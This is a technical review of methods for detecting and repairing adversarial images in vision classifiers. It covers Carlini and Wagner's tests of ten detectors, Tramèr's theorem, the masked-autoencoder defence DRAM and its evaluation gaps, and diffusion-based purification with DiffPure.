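"Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected" (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detection methods. When the attacker used the C&W attack without knowing about the detector, six of the methods were much less effective than their creators believed. Against an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

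One method trained a second network to tell clean images from adversarial ones. It caught 98% of new C&W images on MNIST. To attack it, Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and the detector into a single classifier with one extra class, "adversarial", whose score was

(D(x) + 1) × the highest score of any ordinary class.

The detector's output, D(x), is positive when it rejects the image. The extra class therefore gets the highest score exactly when the detector rejects the image, so an ordinary attack that aims for any other class has to fool both the classifier and the detector. This attack succeeded on every image, and the average L2 change rose only from 2.05 for the unprotected model to 2.31.

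Another detector ran the network 30 times, randomly switching off parts of it each time, and measured how much the predictions varied. It caught 75% of oblivious C&W images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. The combined-classifier attack failed because the detector still caught 60% of the images, and evaluators who stopped there would have judged the detector robust. Carlini and Wagner found that the attack's objective varied too widely in size for gradient descent to work well. When they instead averaged the loss over many fixed samples of the randomised network, the attack fooled the detector 98% of the time.

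That detector was still the best of the ten. On CIFAR-10, it raised the average image change needed to evade detection fivefold, to 1.1, although people still could not see it. On MNIST, the change rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which is close to visible. A method based on the density of clean features did slightly better on MNIST, at 3.81, but had no effect on CIFAR-10.

Besides the 1% false positive standard, Carlini and Wagner recommended testing detectors with strong iterative attacks, against an attacker who knows the detector, and on datasets harder than MNIST. They also recommended publishing code, which had not been released for seven of the ten methods.

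### Turning a detector into a classifier

The failure of ten detectors does not rule out that another could work, but *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a more general reason for doubt. It proves that anyone with a detector robust at distance ε can also build a classifier robust at distance ε/2.

He treats the detector as a classifier that may also reject. It is robust on a clean image x if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects. The requirement to label x correctly rules out a detector that rejects everything. Given an image z, the new classifier works as follows:

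1. Run the detector on z. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects z, search the images within ε/2 of z for one that it accepts.
3. Output the label of the accepted image, or guess if there is none.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce z. Every image in the search is within ε/2 of z, so it is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x. The detector is robust over that whole region, so any image it accepts there must have the correct label. The search always finds an accepted image, because x is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x. The new classifier is therefore correct on every image within ε/2 of x.

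This classifier is impractical because nobody knows how to do the search in step 2 exhaustively for a deep network. But the construction needs no extra training data. It resembles a result about error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The reverse construction turns a classifier robust at ε/2 into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an image if any other image within ε/2 of it gets a different label. If the detector accepts an image z within ε of a clean image x, the point halfway between them must have the same label as z. A classifier that is robust on x gives that halfway point the correct label, so z's label is correct too. Clean accuracy falls because the detector also rejects clean images that have a differently labelled image within ε/2.

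### Checking claims of strong detection

Researchers can use the theorem to judge a detector against results for classifiers, which have been tested much more thoroughly. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 implies that a classifier with 90% at 4/255 exists. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifier trained without extra data had about 79% at that budget.

He applied this check to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. For example, one detector's claimed robust accuracy of 75% at an L2 budget of 2.9 implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best real classifier had 30%. None of the 14 papers claimed a breakthrough in classification. Most had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and later attacks broke several of them.

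Some papers gave only error rates, so Tramèr subtracted these from 100% to get a lower bound on the claimed robust accuracy. One detector had a clean classification error of 5%, missed up to 19% of adversarial images and rejected up to 20% of clean ones. Its claimed robust accuracy was therefore at least 100 − 5 − 19 − 20 = 56% at an L2 budget of 4, while the best classifier had 10% at a budget of 2. The detector's paper also claimed robustness on MNIST at a budget larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker with that budget could often replace one digit with another.

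An AUROC alone cannot be converted in this way, which is another reason to report error rates at a stated threshold. Classifiers have also become more robust since 2021. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench now has 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255, so a detector with a higher claimed robust accuracy at 16/255 would imply a new record for classification.

The theorem does not prove any of these claims false, because a slow classifier might achieve what fast ones cannot. Tramèr doubts this, because adversarially trained networks already reach 100% robust accuracy on their CIFAR-10 training images, which suggests that they lack data rather than computing power. Certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee, also fit the theorem closely, with a detector reaching 37% robust accuracy at 8/255 and a classifier reaching 39% at 4/255.

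Detection still has a real advantage, because handling twice the budget is useful. The argument also doesn't cover some attacks, because it requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure for adversarial patches, the number of adjoining pixels changed, does not. The argument also concerns the worst image within the budget, so excellent detection of oblivious attacks would not imply anything about classification.

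### Detection compared with mitigation

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares detection with mitigation without setting a perturbation budget. A trainer gives the attacker a model f but may keep some information private. The attacker then sends the defender a batch of inputs. Detection succeeds if f is accurate on the batch or the defender flags it. In mitigation, the defender may also replace f's answers, and succeeds if the new answers are accurate or it flags the batch. In both cases, the defender must rarely flag ordinary inputs.

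For classification, Gluch and Goldwasser prove that a detector exists exactly when a mitigator does. A detector becomes a mitigator by returning f's answers along with its flag. A mitigator becomes a detector by flagging any batch on which its answers differ too much from f's. Feature squeezing makes essentially the same comparison, which depends on each input having only one correct label. Where many answers are acceptable, as in text generation, two answers can differ and both be good. They construct a generative task for which, under certain cryptographic assumptions, mitigation is possible but detection is not.

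Their conversion is efficient, unlike Tramèr's, but it achieves less. It does not turn a detector into a classifier that labels every image, because a mitigator may still flag inputs instead of answering. It also keeps the defender's private information hidden from the attacker, which is a less demanding test than giving the attacker the whole detector.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Krakover and colleagues' detector, A⁴D, needs no access to the classifier it protects. It uses CLIP to measure how well an image matches ten phrases, such as "An image with corrupted pixels". It rescales the ten similarities using 200 clean images, then combines them into one score, with weights taken from the direction in which the clean images' similarities vary most. Checking an image takes about 9 milliseconds on one graphics card.

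The table gives its AUROC, in per cent, for attacks on four classifiers. BIM is an iterative form of FGSM, Square is the random-search attack from AutoAttack, and DeepFool, like C&W, looks for a minimal change to the image.

| Classifier attacked | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | BIM | C&W | DeepFool | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 78.0 | 77.6 | 93.6 |
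| ResNet-34 | 94.7 | 98.0 | 96.8 | 96.3 | 86.3 | 85.6 | 95.6 |
| DeiT-Small | 99.2 | 98.2 | 98.4 | 97.8 | 77.3 | 78.6 | 97.8 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 93.8 | 95.4 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 62.8 | 63.5 | 98.2 |

Krakover and colleagues attribute the low figures for C&W and DeepFool to the shape of their perturbations, which follow the edges in the picture, while those of the other attacks look more like noise. Size is probably also a factor, since the other five attacks had a budget of 8/255 and the researchers found that larger perturbations move CLIP's features further. An attacker can exploit the weakness by choosing C&W, even without knowing about the detector. If the detector's scores for clean and adversarial images followed normal distributions of equal width, an AUROC of 63% would mean catching about 3% of adversarial images at a 1% false positive rate.

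The researchers call the method zero-shot because it does not train on adversarial images. However, they chose the phrases by their performance on a validation set and used images from these same seven attacks to choose how to combine the scores. The choice of phrase matters, since "A noisy image" hardly worked. All the attacks target only the classifier. An adaptive attack looks straightforward, because CLIP is public and the attacker can compute gradients through the whole detector. Until somebody tries one, the figures above 99% apply only to oblivious attackers.

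Other detectors struggle with different attacks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports AUROCs on CIFAR-10 of 98.2% for PGD and 97.2% for AutoAttack, but 88.8% for Square and 88.0% for FGSM. *AEGIS* (2026), a detector for vision sensors, averages 91.8% over five types of attack. It does best on FGSM, at 96.1%, and worse on attacks that alter an image's content or geometry. An attack that one detector catches easily may be the hardest for another, so a detector's average depends heavily on the choice of attacks.

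Recent papers increasingly test detectors on attacks not used in training. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains its detector on PGD images, tests it on four other attacks, including C&W and AutoAttack, and reports that performance remains strong. This shows some ability to generalise, but those attacks do not try to evade the detector, so the paper separately evaluates adaptive attacks, which take the detector into account. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors from one network to another, includes four adaptive attacks in its tests on three datasets.

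*Learning to Verify* (2026), which proposes its own detector, says a credible evaluation should attack each detector directly, check that the perturbations stay within the budget, and report how often the attack succeeds.

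## Detecting and repairing images with a masked autoencoder

Tsai and colleagues' method, DRAM, uses one network both to detect and to repair adversarial images. It builds on an earlier repair method by some of the same researchers, which rests on the same premise.

### Repair without knowing the label

An attacker changes an image to raise the classifier's loss for the correct label. The defender could undo this by changing the image to lower the loss, but computing that loss requires the correct label, which the defender is trying to find. In *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021) therefore look for a loss that needs no label and that attacks raise as a side effect.

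Self-supervised learning provides such losses. It trains a network on a task whose answers come from the images themselves, such as working out how far a picture has turned. Mao and colleagues use contrastive learning. They make several randomly cropped and recoloured copies of each image, and the network converts every copy into a list of features, z. For two copies i and j of the same image, the loss is

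−log [ exp(cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ],

where cos is the cosine similarity, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over the copies that the network compares with i, including copies of other images. The loss is low when copies of one image have similar features and copies of different images do not.

Mao and colleagues trained a two-layer network on this task using only clean images, with the classifier's features as input. When they attacked the classifier, the contrastive loss also rose, although the attack had not targeted it. They assume that an attack on the label also damages the image's natural structure, so restoring that structure should help restore the label. To repair an incoming image, they add a little random noise and then take 40 gradient steps to lower the contrastive loss. The repair may change each pixel value by up to twice the attacker's budget.

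The measurements support a modest version of this premise. Repaired images were on average only about 10% closer to the clean originals in the classifier's feature space than the attacked images were. Allowing larger repairs also tended to reduce accuracy on clean images, because the defender cannot tell which images need repair and has to repair them all.

Mao and colleagues also prove that the repair raises an upper bound on the classifier's accuracy. This is weak support, since a higher upper bound does not guarantee higher accuracy. The proof also assumes that the restored structure provides information about the class that the attacked image lacks. But the defender computes the repaired image from the attacked one, so the repaired image cannot contain new information about the class. At best, repair makes the existing information easier for the classifier to use. When Croce and colleagues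 attacked the whole system, the repair left an adversarially trained model slightly less robust than before.

### What a masked autoencoder learns

DRAM keeps this scheme but replaces the contrastive loss with that of a masked autoencoder (MAE). He, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced the MAE in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* as a way to pre-train image networks without labels. An MAE cuts an image into square patches, hides most of them at random, and predicts the missing pixels from the rest. Its encoder, a large transformer, converts the visible patches into features. Its decoder, a much smaller network, reconstructs the image from these features and markers for the hidden positions. He and colleagues found that hiding a large share of the image, such as 75%, makes the task hard enough to be useful. It also makes training at least three times faster, because the encoder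 processes only the visible patches.

DRAM's patches are 14 pixels wide, so a 224 by 224 image has 16 × 16 = 256 of them. Hiding 75% would leave 64 patches to predict the other 192 from.

Let b be a mask with the value 1 where the image is visible and 0 where it is hidden, f the encoder and g the decoder. The MAE loss is

L(x) = ‖(1 − b) ⊙ x − g(f(b ⊙ x))‖₂,

where ⊙ multiplies two images value by value. The first term keeps only the hidden pixels, and the second is the network's prediction of them. No class label appears anywhere, so a defender can compute the loss for any image that arrives.

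Tsai and colleagues chose the MAE because they found contrastive learning and rotation prediction too insensitive to adversarial changes. A network can often predict an image's rotation from broad shapes, ignoring the fine detail that contains adversarial perturbations, but an MAE has to predict the pixels themselves.

*AMRM-Pure*, a later method that also repairs images with MAEs, suggests why attacks raise this loss. When a transformer predicts a hidden patch, its attention weights determine how much it draws on each visible one. In one example, the hidden patch showed a hole in a roll of tape. The MAE relied mainly on a similar hole and the surrounding patches when the image was clean, but on distant patches that looked quite different when it was attacked. The researchers also ran AutoAttack at increasing budgets on 150 images from each of three datasets. Attention changed sharply even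 at small budgets, and the reconstruction loss rose along with it.

The paper proves that the autoencoder's loss on an attacked image is at least half its loss on the clean one, plus a term that grows with the change in attention, minus a constant. A low loss therefore limits how far the attention can have shifted, which is a reason to lower the loss. The proof does not cover the classifier, a separate network that can still mislabel an image whose attention weights in the autoencoder are ordinary.

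### DRAM as a detector

Tsai and colleagues train the MAE on about a million clean ImageNet images and no adversarial ones. They expect clean images to have lower losses than attacked ones, and compare the two with a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far apart two sets of numbers are:

1. Compute the MAE loss for a set of clean reference images.
2. Compute the loss for the incoming sample.
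3. For every possible value v, find the share of reference losses that are no greater than v, F(v), and the same share for the incoming losses, G(v).
4. Take the largest gap between the two, D = max |F(v) − G(v)|.
5. Convert D into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution, and use a threshold on it to decide whether to raise the alarm.

If 90% of the reference losses are below some value but only 40% of the incoming ones are, D is at least 0.5. With reasonably large samples, such a gap is very unlikely to arise by chance, so the p-value is tiny. Tsai and colleagues write that their test rejects samples whose p-value *exceeds* the threshold, but this must be a mistake, because that rule would reject the samples most like the clean ones.

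A more serious omission is the size of the incoming sample. One image with a single mask gives only one loss, too little to describe a distribution. Tsai and colleagues do not specify whether the losses come from many masks on one image or from a batch of images. If they tested batches, the reported detection rates are for batches of only adversarial images. A single adversarial image among hundreds of clean ones would barely change the distribution.

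The table gives the share of adversarial samples that DRAM and three other methods detected on ImageNet, with thresholds set for a 20% false positive rate. The noise-based detector adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the classifier's output changes a lot. The contrastive and rotation detectors use the same test as DRAM with a different self-supervised loss.

| Attack | Budget | Noise-based | Contrastive | Rotation | DRAM |
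|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | L∞ 4/255 | 68.4% | 29.6% | 65.8% | 85.0% |
| FGSM | L∞ 8/255 | 67.4% | 40.8% | 83.7% | 96.8% |
| PGD | L∞ 8/255 | 70.2% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 91.3% |
| PGD | L∞ 16/255 | 67.5% | 81.6% | 96.4% | 98.4% |
| BIM | L∞ 8/255 | 69.7% | 65.8% | 89.3% | 90.2% |
| AutoAttack | not given | 71.2% | 49.5% | 76.5% | 82.0% |
| PGD | L2 1 | 35.4% | 42.9% | 55.1% | 59.0% |
| C&W | L2 1 | 63.0% | 39.8% | 35.2% | 57.4% |

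DRAM's average detection rate is 82%, compared with 74% for rotation and 64% for the noise-based detector. Tsai and colleagues claim that DRAM has the best detection rate on all eight attacks, but in their own figures the noise-based detector does better on C&W. Feature squeezing never caught more than 2.4% of adversarial samples, and a detector that counts how many steps an attack needs never caught more than 12.5%. Picking 20% of samples at random would have done better than either, so both were probably badly configured for the test or relied on the wrong sign of an attack.

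DRAM catches fewer than 60% of samples from the two L2 attacks, probably because their perturbations are small. An L2 budget of 1, spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 image, changes each value by about two-thirds of 1/255. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 distance of up to 12.2. A smaller perturbation disturbs the autoencoder less, but these attacks still reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 1%.

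### False alarms

A false positive rate of 20% makes DRAM impractical as a filter where attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million images, 1,000 of them adversarial, and the average rates apply to single images. DRAM catches 82% of the adversarial images, or 820, but also flags 20% of the 999,000 clean images, or 199,800. Of the 200,620 flagged images, only about one in 245 is adversarial.

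The service would need a false positive rate of about 0.08%, at the same detection rate, to reject no more clean images than adversarial ones. Tsai and colleagues give no results for stricter thresholds. Carlini and Wagner recommend a 1% false positive rate. At that rate, detection would fall from 82% to about 28% if the detector's scores for clean and adversarial images followed normal distributions of equal width. The service would then catch about 280 of the 1,000 adversarial images and reject 9,990 clean ones.

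False alarms matter less when attacks are common, or when the defence repairs flagged images instead of rejecting them. With repair, the harm from a false alarm depends on how long the repair takes and whether the classifier can still label a clean image correctly afterwards.

### Descending the loss to repair an image

DRAM repairs an image by adding a reversal vector, δ, a small change of its own that is meant to counteract the attacker's. It starts with random values within a fixed budget ε and improves them with PGD, the method attackers use, but in the opposite direction:

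δ ← clip(δ − α × sign(∇L(u + δ)), −ε, ε).

Here u is the received image, α is the step size, and clip changes any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted one. After the last step, the classifier labels u + δ.

The minus sign corrects the DRAM update rule printed by Tsai and colleagues, which has a plus. The printed rule would move every pixel value in the direction that raises the MAE loss, attacking the autoencoder and making the damage worse. Their stated objective is to minimise the loss, and their histograms show it falling after repair, so the experiments presumably used a minus. Mao and colleagues and *AMRM-Pure* both print a minus in their equivalent rules.

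The budget on δ is necessary because the MAE loss alone does not preserve what a picture shows. A plain grey rectangle is easy to reconstruct, so without the budget the repair could lower the loss by erasing the subject. Tsai and colleagues do not state the budget, the step size or the number of steps.

The repair was tested on two ResNet-50 classifiers, one with ordinary training and one adversarially trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues. The table shows robust accuracy on ImageNet.

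| Attack | Budget | Ordinary | Ordinary + DRAM | Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained + DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | L∞ 8/255 | 6.39% | 20.54% | 24.95% | 25.43% |
| FGSM | L∞ 16/255 | 8.55% | 14.14% | 13.90% | 14.05% |
| PGD | L∞ 8/255 | 0.00% | 21.34% | 20.38% | 23.21% |
| PGD | L∞ 16/255 | 0.00% | 13.12% | 8.83% | 11.01% |
| BIM | L∞ 8/255 | 0.01% | 20.51% | 20.26% | 23.14% |
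| AutoAttack | not given | 0.10% | 22.40% | 16.08% | 24.84% |
| PGD | L2 1 | 0.65% | 39.57% | 35.11% | 38.71% |
| C&W | L2 1 | 0.84% | 41.79% | 40.82% | 43.75% |

The FGSM budgets here are 8/255 and 16/255, while the detection results list 4/255 and 8/255. Either the two experiments used different images or one set of labels is wrong.

When the attacker ignores the repair, repairing images with the MAE loss raises the ordinary model's accuracy by 6 to 41 points, far more than using the contrastive or rotation loss. Under AutoAttack, repair with the contrastive loss reaches 3.31% accuracy and with the rotation loss 1.49%. Repair works best on the L2 attacks, which DRAM detects worst. Both results make sense if the perturbations are small, since a small change is hard to detect and easier to undo.

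For the adversarially trained model, the abstract gives gains of 3 to 8 points, but the actual gains range from 0.15 points on the larger FGSM attack to 8.76 on AutoAttack. DRAM's AutoAttack gain is probably inflated. Without repair, AutoAttack lowers this model's accuracy more than PGD at 8/255 does, as it should. With repair, it lowers accuracy less, to 24.84% compared with 23.21% under PGD. Mao and colleagues' results show the same reversal. Their repair raised one robust model's accuracy by 7.6 points under AutoAttack but only 2.3 under PGD. The likely reason in both cases is that transferred AutoAttack images are a weak test, since many are unmodified and others are only just misclassified. DRAM's AutoAttack budget is missing, so an exact comparison isn't possible.

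### Comparing repair with adversarial training

The ordinary model with DRAM does better than the adversarially trained model without it on seven of the eight attacks. The lead is less than one point on four of those seven, and is largest on AutoAttack, at 6.3 points. This looks like good evidence that repair can replace adversarial training, because the defender would get similar protection without retraining the classifier.

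But the two models faced different kinds of attack. Tsai and colleagues computed the perturbations on each bare classifier, without the repair step. This attacks the adversarially trained model's whole defence, but it is an oblivious attack on the repaired model because it ignores the repair. The seven wins therefore show that DRAM undoes much of the damage from an attacker who does not expect it, but not how it compares with adversarial training against an attacker who does.

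Tsai and colleagues also do not report how well either classifier labels unattacked images after repair, so a reader cannot tell how much the defence reduces clean accuracy. *AMRM-Pure* allows a rough estimate because its MAE-based repair works in almost the same way. It has 88.57% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, while an undefended network of the same type reaches 94.78% in Chen and Lu (2025), *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*. If the two networks are comparable, the repair reduces clean accuracy by about six points.

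The paper also does not report running times or the number of repair steps. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the autoencoder, so computation grows with the number of steps.

### The defence-aware attack

Tsai and colleagues do consider an attacker who knows about DRAM. This attacker looks for an image u that fools the classifier and also has a low MAE loss, by maximising

L_CE(u, y) − λ × L(u),

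where L_CE is the classifier's loss for the correct label y, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to deceiving the autoencoder. With λ at 0, this is the oblivious attack. As Tsai and colleagues raised λ to 6, the images fooled the bare classifier less often. They concluded that an attacker cannot easily fool both networks at once, and therefore that DRAM withstands adaptive attacks.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because the attacker does not need to fool both networks. The system classifies the repaired image, so if r(u) is the reversal vector that DRAM computes for u, the attacker's real aim is to maximise

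L_CE(u + r(u), y).

An attack could succeed with a very high MAE loss, as long as the image is still misclassified after the repair. The joint loss makes the attacker use part of the budget to keep the MAE loss low as well. This predictably weakens the attack, so the attack's weakness is not evidence that the defence is strong.

The creators of closed-loop control, one of the defences that Croce and colleagues later broke, made a similar mistake when they argued that an adaptive attacker would have to push the defence's corrections towards zero. Croce and colleagues replied that the defence might fail even when its corrections are not zero.

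Tsai and colleagues took the joint-loss attack from Mao and colleagues, who had used it with their contrastive loss and reached the same conclusion. They reasoned that alternating between repairing the image and attacking the repaired version would be more direct but would suffer from unstable gradients. The AID-purifier paper tested its defence with a similar attack, which combined the classifier's loss with the output of the second network. Croce and colleagues later used BPDA to attack the repaired image, and both Mao and colleagues' defence and AID-purifier proved less robust than their static models. DRAM passed the same kind of test that had missed serious weaknesses in these two defences, though this does not prove that DRAM would fail as well.

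A better test would attack DRAM's repaired images with BPDA and use EOT to average over its random masks and starting vectors. If that did not work, the tester could use the repair's intermediate images. Croce and colleagues did this with label-consistency repair, averaging the gradients from all the intermediate images to push the whole sequence towards a wrong label.

Nobody appears to have published such a test of DRAM. The study by Croce and colleagues predates DRAM, and Chen and Lu describe the method but leave it out of their comparisons.

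### How easily attackers can disturb an MAE

If attackers do have to deceive the autoencoder, it matters how hard that is. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) provides indirect evidence by comparing classifiers with the same transformer architecture but different pre-training, all fine-tuned on ImageNet. Like the masked autoencoder, BEiT and PeCo hide patches, but they predict a code for each patch's content instead of its pixels. MoCo v3 uses contrastive learning. The budgets in the table are tiny, at most one of the 255 steps.

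| Pre-training | Clean | PGD, L∞ 0.5/255 | AutoAttack, L∞ 0.5/255 | PGD, L∞ 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 81.8% | 26.2% | 6.1% | 8.8% |
| MoCo v3 | 83.1% | 32.1% | 7.8% | 11.9% |
| BEiT | 83.2% | 25.0% | 4.5% | 6.9% |
| PeCo | 84.5% | 31.2% | 3.9% | 13.1% |
| MAE | 83.6% | 14.3% | 1.6% | 1.9% |

The MAE model has the second-best clean accuracy and the worst robust accuracy under every attack. Huang and colleagues think that predicting raw pixels makes a network rely too much on fine texture and noise, which other networks can partly discard. When they filtered out fine detail and left the broad shapes, the MAE model lost more accuracy than the others. Adversarial perturbations are largely fine detail, so a model that depends on it is easier to fool.

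None of these classifiers had adversarial training, and all of them are fragile. The result is also about classifiers built from an MAE, whereas DRAM uses the autoencoder only to guide the repair of images for a separate ResNet-50. Still, it suggests that the sensitivity to fine detail that Tsai and colleagues value could also be a weakness. A more sensitive autoencoder is better at revealing attacks that don't take it into account, but it may also give more influence to an attacker who targets it.

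Huang and colleagues' own remedy acts at test time. They group the training images into clusters and, for each cluster, learn a pattern of medium and fine detail that lowers the classifier's loss. The system adds the nearest cluster's pattern to each incoming image. The pattern is meant to fill the part of the image that attackers would otherwise use. Huang and colleagues report that this method makes the MAE model more robust than the other pre-trained models while largely preserving clean accuracy.

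### Later repairs based on reconstruction

Chen and Lu train an MAE to do the repair in a single pass, which avoids running an optimisation on every image. During training, their network sees half of an adversarial image and has to produce the whole clean one:

minimise ‖x − g(f(b ⊙ x_a))‖₁,

where x is the clean image and x_a its adversarial version. In use, nothing is hidden, and the network's output goes straight to the classifier. They report that the usual MAE objective alone did not give satisfactory results. Unlike DRAM, the method needs adversarial images for training, so it gives up part of the supposed advantage over adversarial training.

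Under oblivious AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, the method has 88.73% robust and 92.30% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, its robust accuracy is 76.22% and its clean accuracy is 73.67%. True robust accuracy cannot be higher than clean accuracy, because an attacker can leave an image unchanged, so the CIFAR-100 result proves that a stronger attack exists. Chen and Lu suggest that the network mainly learns to turn adversarial images into clean ones, and so may apply an unneeded correction to clean images. They state that they tested only non-adaptive attacks, which they consider the practical setting.

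*AMRM-Pure* is closer to DRAM and much better tested. Like DRAM, it uses PGD under an L∞ limit to lower an MAE's reconstruction loss, but its evaluation attacks the defence with 200 steps of PGD, using exact gradients through the repair and 20 random draws per step. The researchers apply the method to an ordinary MAE and to MaskDiT, which combines masking with a diffusion model, and also fine-tune both with a classification loss. The table shows their results on 512 CIFAR-10 images.

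| Network used for repair | Clean | PGD + EOT, L∞ 8/255 | PGD + EOT, L2 1 | AutoAttack, L∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 88.57% | 40.53% | 53.50% | 40.65% |
| MAE, fine-tuned | 90.09% | 45.15% | 60.72% | 47.15% |
| MaskDiT | 92.03% | 50.57% | 64.53% | 64.97% |
| MaskDiT, fine-tuned | 93.11% | 62.13% | 73.57% | 75.83% |

The first row is the best available guide to how DRAM might do against an informed attacker. Its 40.53% accuracy means that lowering the MAE loss gives real protection even when the attacker can differentiate through the repair. But this is below the 44.04% that Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model from 2017 kept at the same budget. It is far below the 61% to 63% in *AMRM-Pure*'s comparison for newer adversarially trained models, which used a million extra training images. The MAE version does worse still on other datasets, with 14.28% on the harder CIFAR-100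 and 27.59% on the house numbers of SVHN.

Under PGD with EOT, the better test for diffusion-based repair according to the same paper, the fine-tuned MaskDiT version has an accuracy of 62.13%, about the same as that of the adversarially trained models. Its 75.83% under AutoAttack makes it seem much more robust than they are. The difference between it and DRAM comes mostly from the stronger generative model and the fine-tuning, not from the idea of lowering a reconstruction loss.

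Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, address two other weaknesses of this kind of repair. They add noise to an image instead of hiding patches, and measure how well a network can recover the image from the noisy version, on average over several draws of noise. They show that, under certain assumptions, an image with a low average error lies near a local peak in the distribution of natural images. However, a trained network makes mistakes, and some images may have a low error only because of them. Such false minima tend to be narrow, so the method looks for a point where the error stays low even after a further small change:

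minimise over x: max over ‖e‖ ≤ ρ of R(x + e),

where R is the average reconstruction error, e is the further change, ρ is its maximum size, and x must stay within a set distance of the image that arrived. DRAM has no such protection and could settle in one of these narrow minima.

The other weakness is randomness. Hoang and colleagues point to earlier tests in which random repairs lost most of their robustness once the attacker knew the random choices as well as the networks. They fix their noise samples in advance and reveal them to the attacker, which makes the repair deterministic and removes the need for EOT. That attacker may be unrealistically powerful, but this kind of test gives a dependable lower limit on how well a random repair would do, provided the attack is strong. Testing DRAM this way would mean fixing the mask and the starting vector, then attacking through every repair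 step.

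## Repairing images with diffusion models

Researchers used other generative models to repair adversarial images before modern diffusion models existed. PixelDefend used a network that predicts an image pixel by pixel. Defense-GAN used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists a third family, energy-based models, which score how natural an image looks and adjust it to improve the score. None of them matched adversarial training against informed attackers. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* attributes this to GANs reproducing only part of the variety in their training data and energy-based models producing poor images. Diffusion models do better on both counts, and the paper's defence, DiffPure, uses one. According to *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023),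 another group developed a very similar method at the same time.

### How DiffPure works

A diffusion model learns to estimate the noise added to training images in small steps. It can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step to produce a new, realistic image. DiffPure instead starts from the input image and adds only a little noise before running the same removal process.

The amount of noise depends on a time t* between 0 (no noise) and 1 (nothing but noise). If x_a is the attacked image, the noisy version is

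x(t*) = √α × x_a + √(1 − α) × z,

where each value of z comes from a standard normal distribution. The number α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* grows, according to α = exp(−∫ β(s) ds), with the integral running from 0 to t*. The function β, the noise schedule, sets how fast the noise comes in.

For CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, DiffPure uses t* = 0.1. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, give the usual schedule, in which the variance added at each step rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. A t* of 0.1 corresponds to the first 100 steps and makes α about 0.90. The formula then becomes

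x(0.1) ≈ 0.95 × x_a + 0.32 × z.

Diffusion models usually store pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1, twice as wide as the scale from 0 to 1, so the attacker's maximum change of 8/255 becomes 16/255, or 0.063. The factor of 0.95 shrinks it to 0.059. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, more than five times as large. In ordinary 8-bit values, the attacker moves each value by at most 8 steps, and the defender's noise then moves it by about 41.

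At any single pixel, the noise is much larger than the perturbation, but it is random, whereas the perturbation is a pattern across all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Someone who knew both the clean image and the perturbation could subtract the clean image from the noisy one, multiply each remaining value by the matching value of the perturbation, and add up the results. If the attacker used the whole budget at every pixel, the total would be about ten times larger than noise alone would typically produce because, as with the linear classifier, coordinated changes add up while random ones mostly cancel. The noise therefore does not erase the perturbation, and an attacker may find a pattern that still affects the later stages.

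DiffPure then runs the diffusion model backwards from t* to 0, in 100 steps on CIFAR-10. At each step, the network estimates the score, the direction in which the noisy image would become more probable. If s is that estimate, the change in the image over a small negative time step dt is

dx = −½ β(t) × [x + 2s(x, t)] dt + √β(t) dw,

where dw is a small amount of fresh noise. The result goes to an unmodified classifier. Because DiffPure draws noise both at the start and at every step back, it repairs the same image slightly differently each time.

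### How much noise to add

Adding more noise hides more of the attack, but also more of the picture. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* proves that the distributions of clean and attacked images get closer together as noise is added to both, unless they are already equal. The same proof would apply to pictures of cats and pictures of dogs. With enough noise, the two become indistinguishable and no repair can recover the label.

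A second theorem bounds the distance between the repaired image and the clean original. With probability at least 1 − q, for a chosen small q, it is no more than

‖δ‖ + √(1/α − 1) × C₁ + ½ ln(1/α) × C₂,

where δ is the attacker's perturbation, C₁ depends on q and the number of pixel values, and C₂ limits the size of the network's score. The last two terms grow with the noise, so they express what the repair may cost. The theorem does not show a benefit, because the bound is smallest when the defender adds no noise at all. It is also loose. At DiffPure's CIFAR-10 setting, ‖δ‖ is at most 3.5, while the second term alone is at least 26.

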